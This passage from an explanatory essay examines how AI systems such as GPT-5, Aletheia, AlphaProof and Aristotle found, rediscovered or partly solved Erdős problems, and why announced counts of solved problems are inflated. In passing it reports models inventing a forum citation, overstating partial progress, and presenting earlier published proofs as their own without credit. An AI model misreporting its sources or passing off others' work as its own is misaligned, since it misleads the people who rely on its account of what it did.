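| Formalization | 184 | 185 | A listed proof or result put into Lean |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | AI help with rewriting or explaining |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | AI help with computation |

A headline saying "57 Erdős problems solved by AI alone" would misreport the first line, because the category records who did the work, not the outcome. Jiang and colleagues caution that the page mixes full, partial, incorrect and unverified outcomes, and their counts don't separate them. The 57 also can't be compared with the single problem in the January recount to measure growth, because the January figure includes only full solutions.

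The problem counts for all the categories sum to 507, but a problem can be in several categories, and the table doesn't show how often that happens. It shows only that the page covered at least 184 different problems, the number in the largest category.

The wiki's first four categories, which are about who did the mathematics, have 234 listings in total. In the database, only 140 existing problems changed to resolved from October 2025 to the end of June 2026, including those people solved without AI. So at least 94 of the 234 listings, and probably many more, must be something other than newly solved problems: partial results, failures, claims awaiting a check, new proofs of problems already solved, problems that were already solved when they entered the database, or repeats of the same problem under another heading.

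The counts also depend a good deal on the word "significant", which separates the first three categories (118 problems in total) from collaboration (116). Someone has to decide whether choosing the problem, rejecting two bad attempts and suggesting a simpler case to try first amounts to significant involvement. Jiang and colleagues note that the labels are the wiki's own and that they did not set thresholds for them. A slightly stricter or looser editor could move quite a few problems between the two groups, which would change the number that AI appears to have solved by itself.

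### Why the updates stopped

Jiang and colleagues report the notice on the page but give no reason for it. The closest explanation is a remark in Quanta Magazine in August that Tao had "stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on getting work done". This is at most a partial explanation, because the remark doesn't mention the wiki and volunteers could have carried on without Tao.

The workload may also have been part of the reason the page stopped, though this is a guess. For each entry, somebody had to read an argument, judge how much of it came from a person, and look for older papers that might contain it. That was manageable in January, when the page had one full AI solution with no known predecessor. It would have been much harder in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once, but the page had already stopped by then.

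Because of the stop, the wiki does not cover the second half of 2026. Another 31 existing problems changed to resolved between July and mid-October, and the page does not record what AI contributed to any of them. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the link they cite does not point to a fixed version of the page, so later visitors may not be able to reproduce their counts, which describe the page as they saw it on 4 September.

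## Which problems had already been solved in print?

In the January copy of Tao's wiki, 22 of the 25 problems that AI had helped move into the "solved" column already had answers in print. Most of the 22 were literature finds, where someone had asked a model to look for a paper. The rest were rediscoveries, where someone had asked a model for a proof.

### Problem 339

The run of solutions found in the literature began with Problem 339. Suppose A is a set of whole numbers, and every large enough whole number is a sum of at most r members of A, with repeats allowed. The problem asks whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members of A always make up more than a vanishing fraction of all whole numbers.

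Erdős and the mathematician Ronald Graham posed this problem in 1980, in a paper of about 100 pages that contains many other problems and has since been cited roughly 700 times. Anyone searching for a solution by hand would have to work out which of the citing papers dealt with it. People on Bloom's forum had discussed the problem, and it was still listed as open.

Sawhney needed only one query, in which he gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page. "It just told me there was a reference," he told Scientific American. The answer to the problem is yes. According to *Problem #339*, a January 2026 copy of the database entry, Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne proved this in 2003 and also answered a companion question that Erdős and Graham had asked.

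### Ten solutions and ten partial ones

Sawhney and Sellke then ran the same search on every problem that Bloom's site listed as open. As they explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, they gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They gave no hints about the problem. OpenAI's internal tools sent many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the replies. Sawhney and Sellke think that anyone with an ordinary ChatGPT account could have got similar results on any single problem.

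The search found published solutions to ten problems: 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (the second of its two parts), 903, 1043 and 1079. It also found partial progress on ten others that Sawhney and Sellke thought worth adding to the site: 32, 167, 188, 750, 788, 811, 827, 829, 1011 and 1017. The first announcements, in October, reported 11 partial results. The extra one may have been problem 1041, for which the November write-up mentions only a corrected misprint in the problem statement.

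Willems recorded 28 status changes for October 2025. If Bloom relabelled all ten solved problems that month, they account for more than a third of those changes.

The references were generally accurate and easy to check. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress.

### How this differs from a keyword search

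A keyword search only works if the searcher guesses words that appear in the paper. For many Erdős problems this is hard, because the person who solved the problem was working on something else and used different terms. (The problem numbers are no help either, since Bloom assigned them decades after most of the papers came out.)

Problem 515, for example, concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex variable that behave smoothly everywhere. The question is whether every such function f that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. GPT-5 pointed to a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor this problem. Its theorem is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Substituting λ log|f|, which is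 subharmonic, for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ), the function in Problem 515.

The match still needed checking because the logarithm of |f| drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero, and the theorem applies only if the 1984 definition of "subharmonic" allows that. GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages that clarified the definition. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection to Erdős's problem on page 27.

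For problem 750, one of the partial results, GPT-5 had to add a short argument of its own, which it did without being asked. The problem concerns graphs that need infinitely many colours if joined points must have different colours. Erdős asked whether there is such a graph in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no lines between them. A 1982 paper shows something slightly different: there are such graphs in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no lines inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of those points, so it is the set Erdős wanted for any fixed ε.

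The solution to problem 1043 was hard to find because it is a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke, which solved several problems from the same 1958 list. The reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, missed it. The question was whether the region in the problem always casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some line, and Pommerenke mentions a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. Most of the work behind this result is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

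In the first two of these cases, getting from the old paper to a solution of the problem takes a little mathematics. This makes it rather hard to distinguish a literature find from a small new proof. Feng and colleagues class Problem 652 as an autonomous proof, and it only narrowly qualifies as one.

### What the searches missed

After the October finds, Bloom, Tao and others began to report on the site when GPT-5 and similar models had searched for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature.

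The count is quite uncertain. In early December, DeepMind's Aletheia worked through the problems still listed as open and found that at least five had explicit solutions in the literature: 333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105. Problem 1105 may have been added to the list too late for Sawhney and Sellke's October search with GPT-5. The other four have lower numbers and were presumably already listed then, in which case GPT-5 missed them.

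Problem 705 is the most surprising miss. It concerns networks of points in the plane in which two points are joined whenever they are exactly one unit apart. If such a network has no short loops, can its points always be coloured with three colours so that joined points differ? Paul O'Donnell answered no in his 1999 thesis, "High-girth unit-distance graphs". The problem uses both technical terms in that title, "girth" (the length of the shortest loop) and "unit-distance graph" (a network of this kind), so an ordinary keyword search might well have found it.

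People found some of the earlier solutions without AI. In 1947, decades before Erdős posed problem 707, Marshall Hall published an offhand example that disproves it. Feng and colleagues note that AI neither devised nor located this solution.

So a search that comes back empty should lower one's confidence that a solution exists in print, but only somewhat.

### The dispute of October 2025

OpenAI staff announced the literature finds on social media in mid-October, and the wording became less careful as the news spread. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first post was about problem 339 alone and described it as solved "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these as solutions to ten "previously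 unsolved" Erdős problems that had "all been open for decades".

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked it. Weil deleted the post.

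Bloom was right about the post. Problem 1043 had been open for about three years when Pommerenke answered it in 1961. No problem could have been listed as open for decades either, because Bloom's list was less than three years old in October 2025. The Decoder observed that the post's wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

OpenAI can be defended in part, though more for the work than for the post. Sellke's wording was accurate. A hurried reader could miss that "found solutions" can mean either working them out or locating them in the literature. In the November write-up, OpenAI staff and outside researchers classed the whole project as "deep literature search" and said it located previously published solutions. Sawhney and Sellke also make a reasonable case that such searches are worth doing, because mathematicians waste time on problems that have already been solved.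 Bloom objected to the description rather than the method, and was soon running similar searches himself.

Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers. Olson's description fits some of the later rediscoveries better.

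### Problem 333

By December, people were asking models for proofs. Barreto and his friend Liam Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to prompt it by what Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Sawhney and Sellke had told GPT-5 that the site listed the problem as open and asked it to look for a paper that solved it. Unsurprisingly, their prompts mostly produced references, while Barreto and Price's produced proofs.

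Problem 333, their Christmas result, is about writing numbers as sums of two members of a set B. To produce every number this way, B needs at least about √N members among the first N numbers. A set A is sparse if its share of the first N numbers shrinks to zero as N grows. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether, for every sparse A, there is a B that produces all of A but whose number of members up to N grows more slowly than √N.

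The answer is no, which follows from a theorem Erdős and Donald Newman had published in 1977. They showed that for almost all sets of n numbers chosen from the first N, the smallest suitable B has at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is less. If n is about N^0.6 and N is large, √N/2 is the smaller. Combining sets of this size that meet the bound, one from each of infinitely many widely spaced blocks, gives a sparse A for which no slowly growing B works. According to *Problem #333*, a copy of the database entry, Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked this theorem when they asked the question.

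Barreto had announced the proof as the first case, as far as he and Price knew, of a language model fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. The correction came within hours, which makes the 1977 theorem seem easier to find than it was. Feng and colleagues describe the reply, posted under the name KoishiChan, as coming from their team, which already knew the answer because Aletheia had found it earlier in December.

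Barreto admitted the mistake, which he said he had now made twice, and called the experience "quite gut-wrenching." He asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

The same problem therefore counts as a literature find for one AI system and a rediscovery for another. Aletheia's answer presented Erdős and Newman's argument as if it were its own and gave the reference only in the last line. Without that line, Feng and colleagues might have had to classify the result differently.

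### Problem 281

On 281, the AI's argument does differ from the older one. Erdős and Graham posed this problem in 1980 too. It starts with an infinite list of whole numbers n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on. For each number on the list, one chooses a remainder and crosses out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by it. The problem concerns lists for which the numbers left at the end have density zero, whatever remainders one chooses. (The density of a set is the share of the first N numbers that it contains, as N grows.) Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any small ε, there is some k such that using only the first k numbers on the list always leaves a set of density below ε, whatever the remainders.

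The following simple proof is tempting but has a gap. If the answer were no, then for some ε and every k, some choice of remainders would leave density at least ε after k steps. A standard argument combines these choices into a single infinite list of remainders that leaves at least ε after every finite number of steps. The supposed conclusion is that at least ε must be left at the end, which contradicts the assumption.

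The last step is wrong in general. Suppose step n crosses out every number whose remainder on division by 6ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ, which is a share of 1/3ⁿ of all numbers. These shares add up to 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, or one half, so at least half of the numbers remain after any finite number of steps. But every positive number is eventually crossed out, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds it.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Neel Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro. The model avoided this trap with ideas from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Roughly, an argument of this kind shifts all the remainders together and considers every possible shift, instead of a single list of remainders. The set left at the end may vanish for some shifts, as in the example, but the ergodic theorem guarantees that for almost every shift it keeps a density of at least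 ε. This contradicts the problem's assumption that every choice of remainders, including the shifted ones, leaves density zero. Tao commented on the forum that the absence of errors with limits impressed him more than the method did.

The older approach avoids shifts by using a theorem of Rogers, which implies that, for given divisors, crossing out leaves the most numbers when all the chosen remainders are zero. It is therefore enough to consider crossing out the multiples of n₁, n₂ and so on. For multiples, the 1936 theorem of Davenport and Erdős rules out the kind of sudden disappearance in the example above. If nothing of positive density is left at the end, then the density left after k steps must shrink to zero, which settles the problem.

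KoishiChan made this connection after Tao had listed the AI proof as new. Rogers's theorem seems to be unavailable online, which may be why the AI searches did not find it. Erdős apparently didn't know the theorem when he posed the problem, although he had proved the other half of the solution 44 years earlier.

The two theorems in the literature together already implied the answer to 281, so a count of newly settled problems should leave it out. Calling it "already solved" is a stretch, since nobody seems to have combined the theorems for this purpose before January 2026, but an expert who knew both could have answered the question in a minute. The new proof has some value as a second route.

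### Problem 397

Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients. The m-th of these, written C(m) here, is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The sequence begins 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether two products of these numbers can be equal in only finitely many ways, if no coefficient is used twice.

There are infinitely many. Aletheia found that for every k from 3 upwards,

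C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

For k = 3, the left side is the product of the third, fourth and 50th coefficients, and the right side is the product of the second, sixth and 49th. The two smaller coefficients multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. The 50th coefficient is 3.96 times the 49th, and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, so the two sides are equal.

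The general proof is a few lines of school algebra. Going from C(x − 1) to C(x) multiplies the coefficient by 2(2x − 1)/x. Let s = 2k − 1. With only the four smaller coefficients, the left side is s²/(4s² − 1) times the right. The remaining pair was chosen to cancel that factor, because 8k² − 8k + 2 equals 2s², and going from C(2s² − 1) to C(2s²) multiplies by (4s² − 1)/s².

After Aletheia's run, other people got the same counterexample using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together. Somebody then noticed that the problem was essentially identical to a question on the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Feng and colleagues mention that one person had complained in an online discussion of the test that the question was "too easy".

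For problem 397, the AI's solution matches the human one, and two different AI systems arrived at the same formula. The formula may simply be the natural one to try, or both systems may have learned it from olympiad material, which is common on the internet and an obvious choice for training a mathematical model. The solutions alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, the problem had been labeled "open" because nobody had connected it with an exam question that talented teenagers could solve.

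### Problems 659 and 1089

The earlier work on Problem 659 appeared on a blog. The problem asks for n points in the plane such that any four determine at least three different distances, while the total number of different distances stays below a constant times n/√(log n). Aletheia took its points from a slightly skewed grid in which every squared distance is a whole number. It listed the six possible shapes of four points with only two distances and showed that none fits in the grid.

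Adam Sheffer had posted essentially the same result in 2014, from joint work with Ben Lund. Sheffer was not trying to solve the full problem, and his post omits one of the six shapes, a trapezoid with a base as long as its diagonals. Aletheia's argument rules out this shape in one sentence by noting that the ratio of its squared distances is irrational, which is impossible when the squared distances are all whole numbers. A strict referee could call the AI's proof the first complete one, but Feng and colleagues chose the more modest label of rediscovery.

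Problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances, and how that number grows with d. For n of at least 2, the answer is about d^(n−1)/(n − 1)! when d is large. Half of Aletheia's proof is a simple construction, and the other half relies on a theorem cited from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton. That paper is the sequel to a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, which already contained the complete answer in a remark. The two seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

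### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues think Problem 1089 is very likely an example of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source. They read the record of Aletheia's reasoning and found that Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper but mentioned the 1983 sequel many times. The two papers have very similar titles and authors.

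A record of what a model consulted while solving a problem can't show what it had learned before. Aletheia didn't consult Sheffer's blog while solving Problem 659, but this rules out little more than direct copying from the blog.

The clearest case, which is not an Erdős problem, appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, describe asking the model about a type of error-correcting code. They wanted to find r(n), the smallest number of checks such a code needs to avoid a certain family of patterns built from n points. A simple argument shows that n checks are enough. GPT-5 first produced arguments that n checks were also necessary, and at one point cited a forum discussion that did not exist. When they objected, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary.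 They then found a construction of their own that needs no more than that, and believed they had exactly solved a question they had wondered about for years.

Noga Alon had published the same bound nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly Alon's, but GPT-5 presented it without citing his paper. When GPT-5 Pro was asked in a new conversation what was known about the problem, it named the paper.

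Lean can't show whether a problem had already been solved in print. If one model copies a proof from a 1977 paper and another works out the same proof from scratch, the two Lean files can be identical, and both pass. Searching Lean's own library would miss most earlier solutions, because mathematicians have formalized only a tiny part of the research literature.

Comparing the arguments gives better, though not conclusive, evidence. A proof that takes a different route from the known one, as for Problem 281, probably wasn't copied. A line-by-line match with an old proof is suspicious, but short problems often have only one natural solution, which two people might find independently.

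### Why AI results so often turn out to be old

Feng and colleagues remark that human mathematicians rarely announce a result that turns out to be in print already. With AI and Erdős problems, this happened repeatedly within a few weeks, with Problems 281, 333, 397 and 1026, the last of which people and AI worked on together.

Their explanation is that the solutions were simple. Someone who proved something like 397 would probably not think of publishing it as a research result, and might never mention it to anybody. If it did get into print, it would be as a remark or an exercise, which a later search is unlikely to find. They also suggest that people may have found all of the remaining AI solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and not thought them worth writing down. This can't be tested, but it is plausible for the easiest problems and much less plausible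 for a hard result like OpenAI's later disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which surprised the specialists.

### From nine new results to four

The number of new results in the DeepMind project fell several times. After screening 700 problems, Feng and colleagues at one stage thought they had nine new autonomous solutions. They then spent more time on searching the literature and checking what the problems meant than on any other part of the work, and they sent the solutions privately to outside experts. By the time they published at the end of January 2026, the number had fallen to five.

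In the version of 5 February, Feng and colleagues reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery after an observation by van Doorn. The January version had counted it as one of three partial results. The change raised the number of problems already solved in print from eight to nine, out of the same total of 13, and left four others instead of five. Feng and colleagues say that none of the reductions in their count came from finding a mistake in the mathematics.

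This happened a week before Scientific American's article and shows how quickly a count of new solutions could go out of date. Such revisions don't affect the count of status changes in the database.

The February version is also inconsistent about problem 281. It lists 281 among eight problems that language models had fully and autonomously resolved, and credits the solution to other people. A few pages earlier, Feng and colleagues name 281 among the AI results that were redundant with the literature, though they add in a footnote that the AI's solution differs from the existing one. Both statements are defensible, because the first is about whether the proof is new and the second is about whether the answer is. If only new answers count, the list drops to seven problems.

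## Which results were partial or answered a different question?

A proof can be correct and new and still leave an Erdős problem open. It may answer only one of several questions, improve an estimate without finding the exact value, prove a variant, or solve a version that Erdős probably did not intend. Of the 92 problems in the broadest count of Tao's wiki in January 2026, 37 were included only because of partial results.

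### One question out of several

Bloom's site often puts related questions under one number. Problem 935 has three about the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after dividing out every prime factor that occurs only once. For example, the powerful part of 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 is 4. Erdős asked how large the powerful part can be for a product of several consecutive numbers starting at n.

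Aletheia answered the second question by showing that, with three or more consecutive numbers, the powerful part can exceed any fixed multiple of n². The equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many whole-number solutions, and each gives two consecutive numbers, n = 8y² and n + 1 = x², whose prime factors all appear at least twice. Together they contribute more than n² to the powerful part. Aletheia then showed that for infinitely many primes p, some solution makes n + 2 divisible by p². For example, x = 99 and y = 35 give n = 9,800 and n + 2 = 9,802, which is divisible by 13², so the powerful part of the product is more than 169n².

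Feng and colleagues compare this to a graduate student exercise. The other two questions look harder. One is whether the powerful part eventually becomes a negligible share of the whole product. Feng and colleagues note that the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a sum, would imply that it does.

Problem 1040, from a 1958 paper, has two questions about polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in a given infinite closed set F in the complex plane. Each polynomial has a region where its absolute value is below 1, and both questions concern how small the area of that region can get. The first is whether this lower limit depends only on the transfinite diameter of F, a standard measure of the set's size. The second is whether the area can get arbitrarily close to zero whenever that diameter is at least 1.

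Aletheia settled the first question with two examples. One set consists of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every root then lies between 0 and 1, so every point inside the circle of radius 1/2 around 1/2 is less than 1 away from every root, and the area is at least π/4, or about 0.785. The other set consists of the first set and a copy of it shifted by a distance R. The polynomial z(z − R) has one root in each copy, and its region has an area of at most 2π/(R² − 4), or about 0.065 for R = 10. Both sets have transfinite diameter zero, so the transfinite diameter doesn't determine the area. On the second question, Aletheia misapplied someone else's partial result, and Feng and colleagues left that argument out.

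Neither the result on problem 935 nor the one on 1040 is enough to turn an entry green. But a list of problem numbers doesn't show which part of a problem AI solved, so anyone who counts the numbers will count both the same as complete solutions.

### Problem 654

Aletheia completely answered the listed version of Problem 654, but Feng and colleagues called the result partial. Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others when n is large. Every point has at least (n − 1)/3 different distances to the others, because at most three points can be equally far from it.

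The answer is no. Aletheia's counterexample puts half of the points on the vertical axis, at heights ±3^k, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions ±2^j. The exponents k and j both run from 10 to m + 9, which gives 2m points on each axis, so n = 4m.

No four of these points lie on a circle. A circle crosses a straight line at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each axis. When two lines cross and each cuts a circle twice, the product of the two distances from the crossing point to the circle is the same on both lines. Here the axes cross at the origin, and the product is a power of 3 on the vertical axis and a power of 2 on the horizontal one. These can't be equal unless both are 1.

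The 2m points on the horizontal axis come in mirror-image pairs, and both members of a pair are equally far from any given point on the vertical axis, so that point has only m different distances to them. The other 2m − 1 points on the vertical axis add at most one new distance each. The total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis. With 40 points, no point has more than 29 different distances to the others.

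(Aletheia's proof also shows, at some length, that distances along an axis are whole numbers and distances between the axes are irrational. The bound doesn't need this, since any overlap would only reduce the count.)

Feng and colleagues called this partial because of two older papers. According to Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #654*, a January 2026 copy of the database entry, Erdős and János Pach had also asked about points with no three on a line, a condition that rules out Aletheia's example. In that case, they asked only whether some point must have at least (1/3 + c)n distances for some fixed c above zero. Aletheia identified the extra condition and attempted that version too, but its solution was wrong.

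Not counting Problem 654 as solved was a cautious choice. The counterexample does answer the question as listed, which Erdős himself called "perhaps too optimistic", but it does not show what happens when the points are not lined up.

### Better bounds

Some problems ask for a number or a rate of growth, and AI can get closer to the answer without finding it. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score best, has produced several such partial results.

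Problem 36 is about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each k, one counts the pairs in which the number from the first set exceeds the number from the second by k, and then takes the largest of these counts. How small can that largest count be, as a share of n, when n is large? Mathematicians had shown that the answer is between about 0.379005 and 0.380927. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had lowered the upper figure to 0.380924. That is a genuine improvement, but the exact value is still unknown. (It also came five months before the period that Howlett's figure covers.)

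Problem 507 is to place n points in a disc so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, and to estimate how fast that triangle's area shrinks as n grows. AlphaEvolve found better arrangements for particular small numbers of points in related shapes, but these are little help in estimating the rate. It also improved a construction for Problem 1097 but did not solve the problem, which concerns how many different gaps the evenly spaced triples in a set of n whole numbers can have.

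Partial results and answers to a different question belong in the commentary on a problem and shouldn't change its status. They end up in a count of "resolutions" only if someone counts every improvement AI made.

### Variants

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, proved a variant of Problem 949. The original problem concerns a set S of real numbers in which no two members add up to a third. It asks whether there must be a set A outside S, with as many members as there are real numbers, such that every sum of two members of A is also outside S. Erdős suggested that if the answer was no, the same question could be asked when S is a Sidon set, in which different pairs always have different sums. *Problem #949*, another January 2026 copy from Open-access mathematical research insights, records that AlphaProof found a proof of the Sidon version and Yaël Dillies posted it.

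Neither version's condition implies the other's. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 form a Sidon set but fail the original condition, because 2 + 3 = 5. The numbers 1, 3 and 5 satisfy the original condition but are not a Sidon set, because 1 + 5 = 3 + 3. So AlphaProof had answered Erdős's follow-up question while the main one was still unanswered.

Problem 477 concerns polynomials f of degree at least 2 with whole-number values. The question is whether there is a set A such that every whole number can be written in exactly one way as a member of A plus a value of f. The main Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 477* is that such a set exists for every f, so a single polynomial without one would disprove it. The page also has a much stronger statement, that no f has such a set, which is probably true according to the accompanying note. AlphaProof's contribution was again a variant, and it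 did not prove the stronger statement.

Solving a variant can sometimes settle the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of Problem 26, where an AI agent disproved a weaker claim than the one in the original problem, which means the original claim is false too. Before excluding a variant from a count, someone therefore has to check whether the result implies an answer to the original question.

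### Problem 124

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Harmonic's tool Aristotle, which within hours produced a proof that passed Lean's check. The listed problem starts with a few different whole numbers, all at least 3, called the bases. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number can be made by adding powers of these bases, including the zeroth power, 1, and using each power of each base at most once.

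It can. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The three 1s make every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, adding the 4 to 10, and adding the 7 to 17. This continues forever if the next power is always at most one more than the sum of the powers before it, a principle known as Brown's criterion. The condition on the fractions guarantees this. If the next power is x, the earlier powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the earlier powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1.

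The problem that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996 is harder. It excludes the 1s, and more generally all powers with exponents below a chosen value. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Without the 1s, the argument above no longer works. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 can no longer make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and the question is whether such gaps eventually stop. Erdős asked the easier version in two problem collections in 1997, and the site listed that version.

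Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev announced the result on X, writing "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute" (quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*). Alexeev was more careful, writing only that he believed the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the site's page, or slightly stronger.

Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site, asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before people got too excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was right, and people should check for an earlier solution. A few hours later Bloom wrote that the proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source", but that this was the easier of two versions and about as hard as a competition problem.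 He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it in the 30 years it had been open, and said he had just typed it into the site and moved on.

Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the hard version in 1997 and miswritten it. He also noted, as a reason to doubt this, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its four authors may have overlooked it.

Bloom said he was inclined to keep the problem listed as open, add the missing condition to the main statement and mention the solved version in the remarks. Alexeev thought this was reasonable, but suggested that Bloom could also list the two versions as separate problems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from its collection of Lean statements, now includes both versions. It credits the solution of the easier one to Alexeev "using Aristotle" and lists the harder one as a conjecture.

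Bloom's plan leaves the number of solved problems unchanged and Alexeev's alternative raises it by one, although the mathematics is the same. Someone working from the announcement would have counted a solved problem either way.

### When Erdős made the mistake

Problem 124 was fairly easy to diagnose because the solution was suspiciously short, but Problem 75 took longer. It concerns infinite graphs that need ℵ₁ colours if joined points must have different colours, where ℵ₁ is the next size of infinity after that of the whole numbers. The question is whether there is such a graph in which, for every ε > 0, any n points include more than n^(1−ε) with no lines between them once n is large enough. Aletheia correctly showed that there is, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020.

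Another DeepMind model addressed a stronger version, in which some fixed fraction of the n points must have no lines between them. It used a graph whose points are pairs (x, y), with x before y in some huge ordered set, and joined each (x, y) to every (y, z). Given any n of these pairs, one can toss a coin for each element that occurs in them and keep the pairs whose first element came up heads and second tails. No two pairs that remain are joined, because y would have to be both heads and tails. On average a quarter of the pairs survive, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least n/4 of them. (Feng and colleagues had to repair a different step, about the number of colours, by assuming an extra axiom.)

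Outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that this wasn't the intended problem, which also required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The graph made of pairs has more. Bloom had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out that condition, although Erdős had stated the problem correctly in 1982 and in another 1995 paper.

Problem 1077 was also misstated, and AI produced a correct result on it. Feng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with 50 answers that were technically correct but missed the intended question.

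### What Lean can't check

Adamczewski and Bloom check Lean proofs with a program called Comparator, which requires the submitted theorem to be identical to a trusted copy and blocks redefinition of its terms. This prevents a model from changing the question, but it doesn't catch errors in the trusted copy. Bloom therefore read each of the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean for their benchmark, but Epoch AI warned in September 2026 that errors might remain.

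Problem 741 is ambiguous even when copied correctly, because "density" can mean more than one thing. As N grows, a set's share of the first N numbers may settle on one value, or it may keep swinging between a higher level, the upper density, and a lower one, the lower density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent showed that the answer is no if the share has to settle, and yes for upper density. The question remains open for lower density.

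The agent was part of AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind framework. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran the framework on Erdős problems and on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. For the sequences, the agent first had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right opening terms, which catches many bad translations. Most Erdős problems have no list of known values for this kind of check.

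They also tried a problem from the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two families of functions coincide. The agent solved it for functions with real values, and Green then told them that he had meant complex values. The agent disproved that version as well, using a candidate counterexample from numerical experiments. Erdős is no longer alive to clarify his problems, so people have to work out what he meant from his papers.

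### Nine, seven, five or four

Tsoukalas and colleagues write that their agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but the 353 were Lean statements, and a problem with several parts or variants can have more than one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine results belong to seven problems. Two of these, Problems 12 and 138, remained open. For 138, the agent had settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed. The site marks the other five as solved, or four if we exclude Problem 741, where the meaning of "density" is ambiguous.

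All four numbers describe the same set of correct proofs. The announcement came in May 2026, too late to affect Howlett's figure. But the wiki Howlett cited also listed partial results and variants by problem number.

### Recording without counting

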